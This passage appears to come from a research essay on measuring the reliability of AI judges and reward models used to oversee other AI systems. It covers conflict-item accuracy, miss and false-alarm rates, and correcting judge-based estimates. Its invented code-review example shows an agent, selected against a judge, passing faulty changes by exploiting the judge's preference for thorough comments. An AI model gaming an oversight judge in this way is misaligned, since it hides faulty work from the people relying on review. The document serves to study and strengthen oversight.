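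That conclusion would be premature because the judges' own errors determined which items went into this subset, and only 39 of the 245 are omissions. The 95% intervals on omissions overlap, at 46% to 72% for Sonnet and 56% to 83% for Haiku. On the 139 items that Li and colleagues built independently of those errors, the gap disappeared, with Sonnet at 36.7% on omissions and Haiku at 33.3%. Sonnet was still the best judge overall, at 76.3%.

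Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini did best on omissions in this second set, at 56.7% and 51.7%, though they were among the three weakest judges overall. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions. But random choice would score 50%, and GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy was 51.1%, so it may have been choosing at random. The stronger judges did worse than chance on omissions. To make these items hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had added one or two true statements to each wrong answer and a minor flaw to each right one. The stronger judges may have detected both and given them more weight than the missing qualification.

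A profile also describes a judge only on a particular benchmark. Rankings for position were similar across the six benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but rankings for types of error carried over only partly. Between JudgeBench and the adversarial, biased rewrites in JudgeBench-Pro, Haiku lost an average of 47.0 points across three conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10.9. This comparison is especially relevant to anyone who expects the overseen system to look for weaknesses in the judge.

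A low score on a subset can also come from something as simple as missing instructions in the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the reward model INF-ORM-70B chose the morally acceptable action in only 39% of one set of everyday cases. With instructions added to the prompt, it scored 99.6%.

### Accuracy as a line over the conflict share

A profile still leaves open how often each condition will occur in use. For oversight, nobody knows the conflict share in advance, and training the overseen system on the judge's verdicts may raise it. It is therefore more informative to use the mixture formula to show accuracy at every c:

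A(c) = A₊ − c(A₊ − A₋)

This is a straight line from A₊ at c = 0 to A₋ at c = 1. Its minimum is the smaller of the two subset accuracies, which is the worst-group accuracy when there are two groups. The best reason to report worst-group accuracy is that it doesn't require a forecast of c.

The line also helps users who can tolerate some conflict items. If a user needs accuracy of at least m, and m lies between A₋ and A₊, the evaluator is good enough as long as c stays below (A₊ − m)/(A₊ − A₋). Evaluator X, at 98% and 40%, stays above 80% until c reaches 0.31. The smallest reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 90.3% on RM-Bench's Easy items and 54.8% on its Hard items, so it would stay above 80% until c reaches about 0.29. The Llama-based model trained on the same pairs scored 97.0% and 86.5%, so it would stay above 80% at any mix of the two.

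All of this assumes that A₊ and A₋ stay fixed. A policy under training may produce conflict items that are harder than any in the benchmark, and accuracy could then fall below the lowest point on the line. This is the main reason to test an evaluator on an optimised policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test distribution can't show whether a fix removed a bias or moved it to another cue. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run against the corrected reward model, using at least two starting policies from different model families, and tracking length, expressed confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works on bias reduction that they surveyed reported enough to show that the bias had gone.

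These tests require people to label a new set of outputs each time, and the results apply only to the policies and the amount of optimisation tested. For example, results from choosing the best of 16 responses are weak evidence of what a long training run would produce.

### Missed problems and false alarms

Many overseers flag outputs one at a time instead of comparing pairs. They can make two kinds of mistake. The *missed-problem rate* is the share of bad outputs that the judge lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it flags. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations:

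| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Missed-problem rate | 24% | 43% |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

B has higher plain accuracy than A, but a judge that never flagged anything would score higher still, at 91.7%. A has higher balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. They are right for comparing models, but for oversight the choice depends on how harmful missed violations and false alarms are. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or 4 for each extra catch.

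The number of false alarms per extra catch depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of outputs that are bad. If only 1% of responses were violations and both judges kept the same error rates, A would catch about two more per 1,000 responses than B and raise about 69 more false alarms, or roughly 36 for each extra catch. Only one in 20 of A's alarms would be real, and reviewers may well stop reading them carefully. A report should therefore give the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the prevalence, so that readers can recalculate for their own setting.

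Judges with nearly the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, against the correct answers. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. But on 124 items where at least 90% of the combinations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. More detailed prompts also made judges stricter. False acceptances fell from 81.3% of all errors with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed.

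The exact figures from this experiment deserve some caution because most of the labels came from the judges' own majority verdict and a Gemini model wrote the answers. The share of errors that are false acceptances also rises with the proportion of wrong answers, since the judge has more chances to accept one. The false acceptance rate among wrong answers and the false rejection rate among correct answers don't have this problem.

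### Correcting estimates that rest on a judge

Error rates can also help correct the numbers that a judge produces. If a judge accepts 66% of a model's answers, the true share of good answers is probably not 66%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge accepts good answers correctly and some bad ones by mistake, so the share it accepts is

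p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7). If such a judge accepts 66% of all answers, the corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6, or 60%. The raw figure is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above.

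People have to label some answers to estimate q₁ and q₀, and this adds uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the 95% interval around the 60% estimate is about 8 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of further answers. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 7 points either way. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers is worth using only if it is right at least 85% of the time, and more than that when θ is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

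The correction assumes that q₁ and q₀ are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers being graded. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length or style can make this assumption false. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. That would correct for a change in the mix of short and long responses, but not for a policy that has learned to write more convincing wrong answers of the same length.

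Correcting with old rates can make the error larger, as an invented example shows. Suppose an old model is right 60% of the time and the judge has the rates above. Its successor is right only 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so q₀ falls to 0.5. The judge accepts 66% of the old model's answers and 72% of the new one's. Correcting both with the old rates gives 60% and 70%. The correction increases the new model's apparent lead from 6 points to 10, although the new model is actually 5 points worse.

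Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. In one biology comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between them, and the interval for that difference before relying on a corrected comparison. Following this advice would require collecting new labels after training a policy on the judge's scores.

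### A worked report

The invented report below covers a judge that approves or rejects code changes. The judge's developers suspect that thorough comments sway its decisions. They tested it on 2,000 first drafts from a coding agent. Then they had the agent write 16 versions of each of 500 further changes and submit the version the judge scored highest. Engineers established which changes were sound. Ranges are 95% intervals.

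| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Cues checked | Thorough comments, length of the change, a claim that tests passed |
| Prevalence | 400 of 2,000 changes are faulty (20%) |
| Comments-only baseline | 87% (approving everything scores 80%) |
| Conflict share for comments | 0.13, or 260 items: 100 faulty changes with thorough comments and 160 sound ones without |
| Headline accuracy | 93% (92–94%) |
| Accuracy on cue-consistent items | 96% (95–97%) |
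| Conflict accuracy | 75% (69–80%) |
| False-alarm rate | 4% (3–5%) |
| Missed-problem rate | 17% (13–20%) |
| Missed problems without thorough comments | 24 of 300, or 8% (5–12%) |
| Missed problems with thorough comments | 42 of 100, or 42% (33–52%) |
| Label audit | Engineers rechecked all 275 apparent conflict items and changed 16 labels; they rechecked 200 other items and changed 1 |
| Accuracy after best-of-16 | 92% |
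| Conflict share after best-of-16 | 0.13 (64 of 500) |
| Missed problems after best-of-16 | 36 of 60, or 60% (47–71%) |

The other entries use the corrected labels. The audit of the 200 other items suggests that about eight wrong labels remain among the items nobody rechecked. A full report would also give the conflict figures for the other two cues.

Selection hardly changed accuracy or the conflict share, but the missed-problem rate rose from 17% to 60%. Conflict items for comments include both faulty changes that the judge may approve because they have thorough comments and sound changes that it may reject because they lack them. Selection removed most of the sound changes without comments and left faulty ones with comments, so the overall conflict share stayed about the same. Among faulty changes, the share with thorough comments rose from 25% to 90%. Reports on flagging tasks should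 therefore give the conflict share separately for good and bad outputs.

This shift doesn't explain the whole increase. With 90% of faulty changes well commented, the judge would miss about 39% of them at its original error rates (0.9 × 42% + 0.1 × 8%). It missed 60%, so the faulty changes that survived selection were also harder to detect than those in the benchmark. Although selection reduced the share of faulty changes from 20% to 12%, the judge approved 36 faulty changes in 500, compared with about 17 in 500 before. For a firm that wants to run this agent overnight, that is probably the most important comparison in the report, and the headline accuracy doesn't show it.

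### What developers and evaluators report now

Li and colleagues observe that most reports still summarise a judge with a single accuracy or agreement score. Studies often lack even that. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgments.

AI developers also rely on automated grading in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in the same kind of audit. As in Fiedler's comparisons, a small difference between two models could come from a change in the grader's error rates instead of a change in behaviour. To interpret these rankings, readers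 need the grader's missed-problem and false-alarm rates on each model. Elsewhere in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic does classify the result of a test of influence campaigns as inconclusive, because the test appears saturated and uses simulated targets instead of people.

Some evaluators publish their graders' errors. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives mean absolute errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its automated graders. The best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. These figures are useful, but a mean absolute error doesn't show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh.

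Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports a separate, signed score for each cue. Five AI judges compared pairs of responses that deserved a tie, and the score is the share of verdicts for the response with the cue minus the share for the other one. Markdown scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no judge scored above 0.04 for position. For length, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the Markdown pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five AI judges. The sample is tiny, but a human baseline like this helps readers decide how much of a preference is bias.

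### The costs of fuller reports

Reporting more figures gives a developer more chances to emphasise a flattering one, and it also produces more flukes. Testing seven judges under eight conditions gives 56 results, and about three of their 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. Developers can limit both problems by naming the main figure before they run the test. For oversight, a sensible choice is the missed-problem rate on the worst cue group, measured after optimisation.

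Small subsets are a harder problem. The 42% in the worked report is based on only 100 faulty changes, so its interval is 19 points wide. Halving that width would take about 400 such changes, which engineers would have to find and check. Noise also means that the lowest of many subset scores tends to be too low, so it seems better to check a few plausible cues with several hundred conflict items each than dozens of cues with 30 each.

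Published cues can also become training targets. A judge's developers might remove its preference for thorough comments but leave it just as dependent on claims that tests passed. The coding agent's developers might make it add comments to everything. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing error rates while keeping the test items, and perhaps some of the cues, private. But secrecy does little to protect against a policy trained on the judge's verdicts, because training can reinforce use of a cue that nobody has named. Keeping a cue private will probably do more to leave the judge's users unaware of it.
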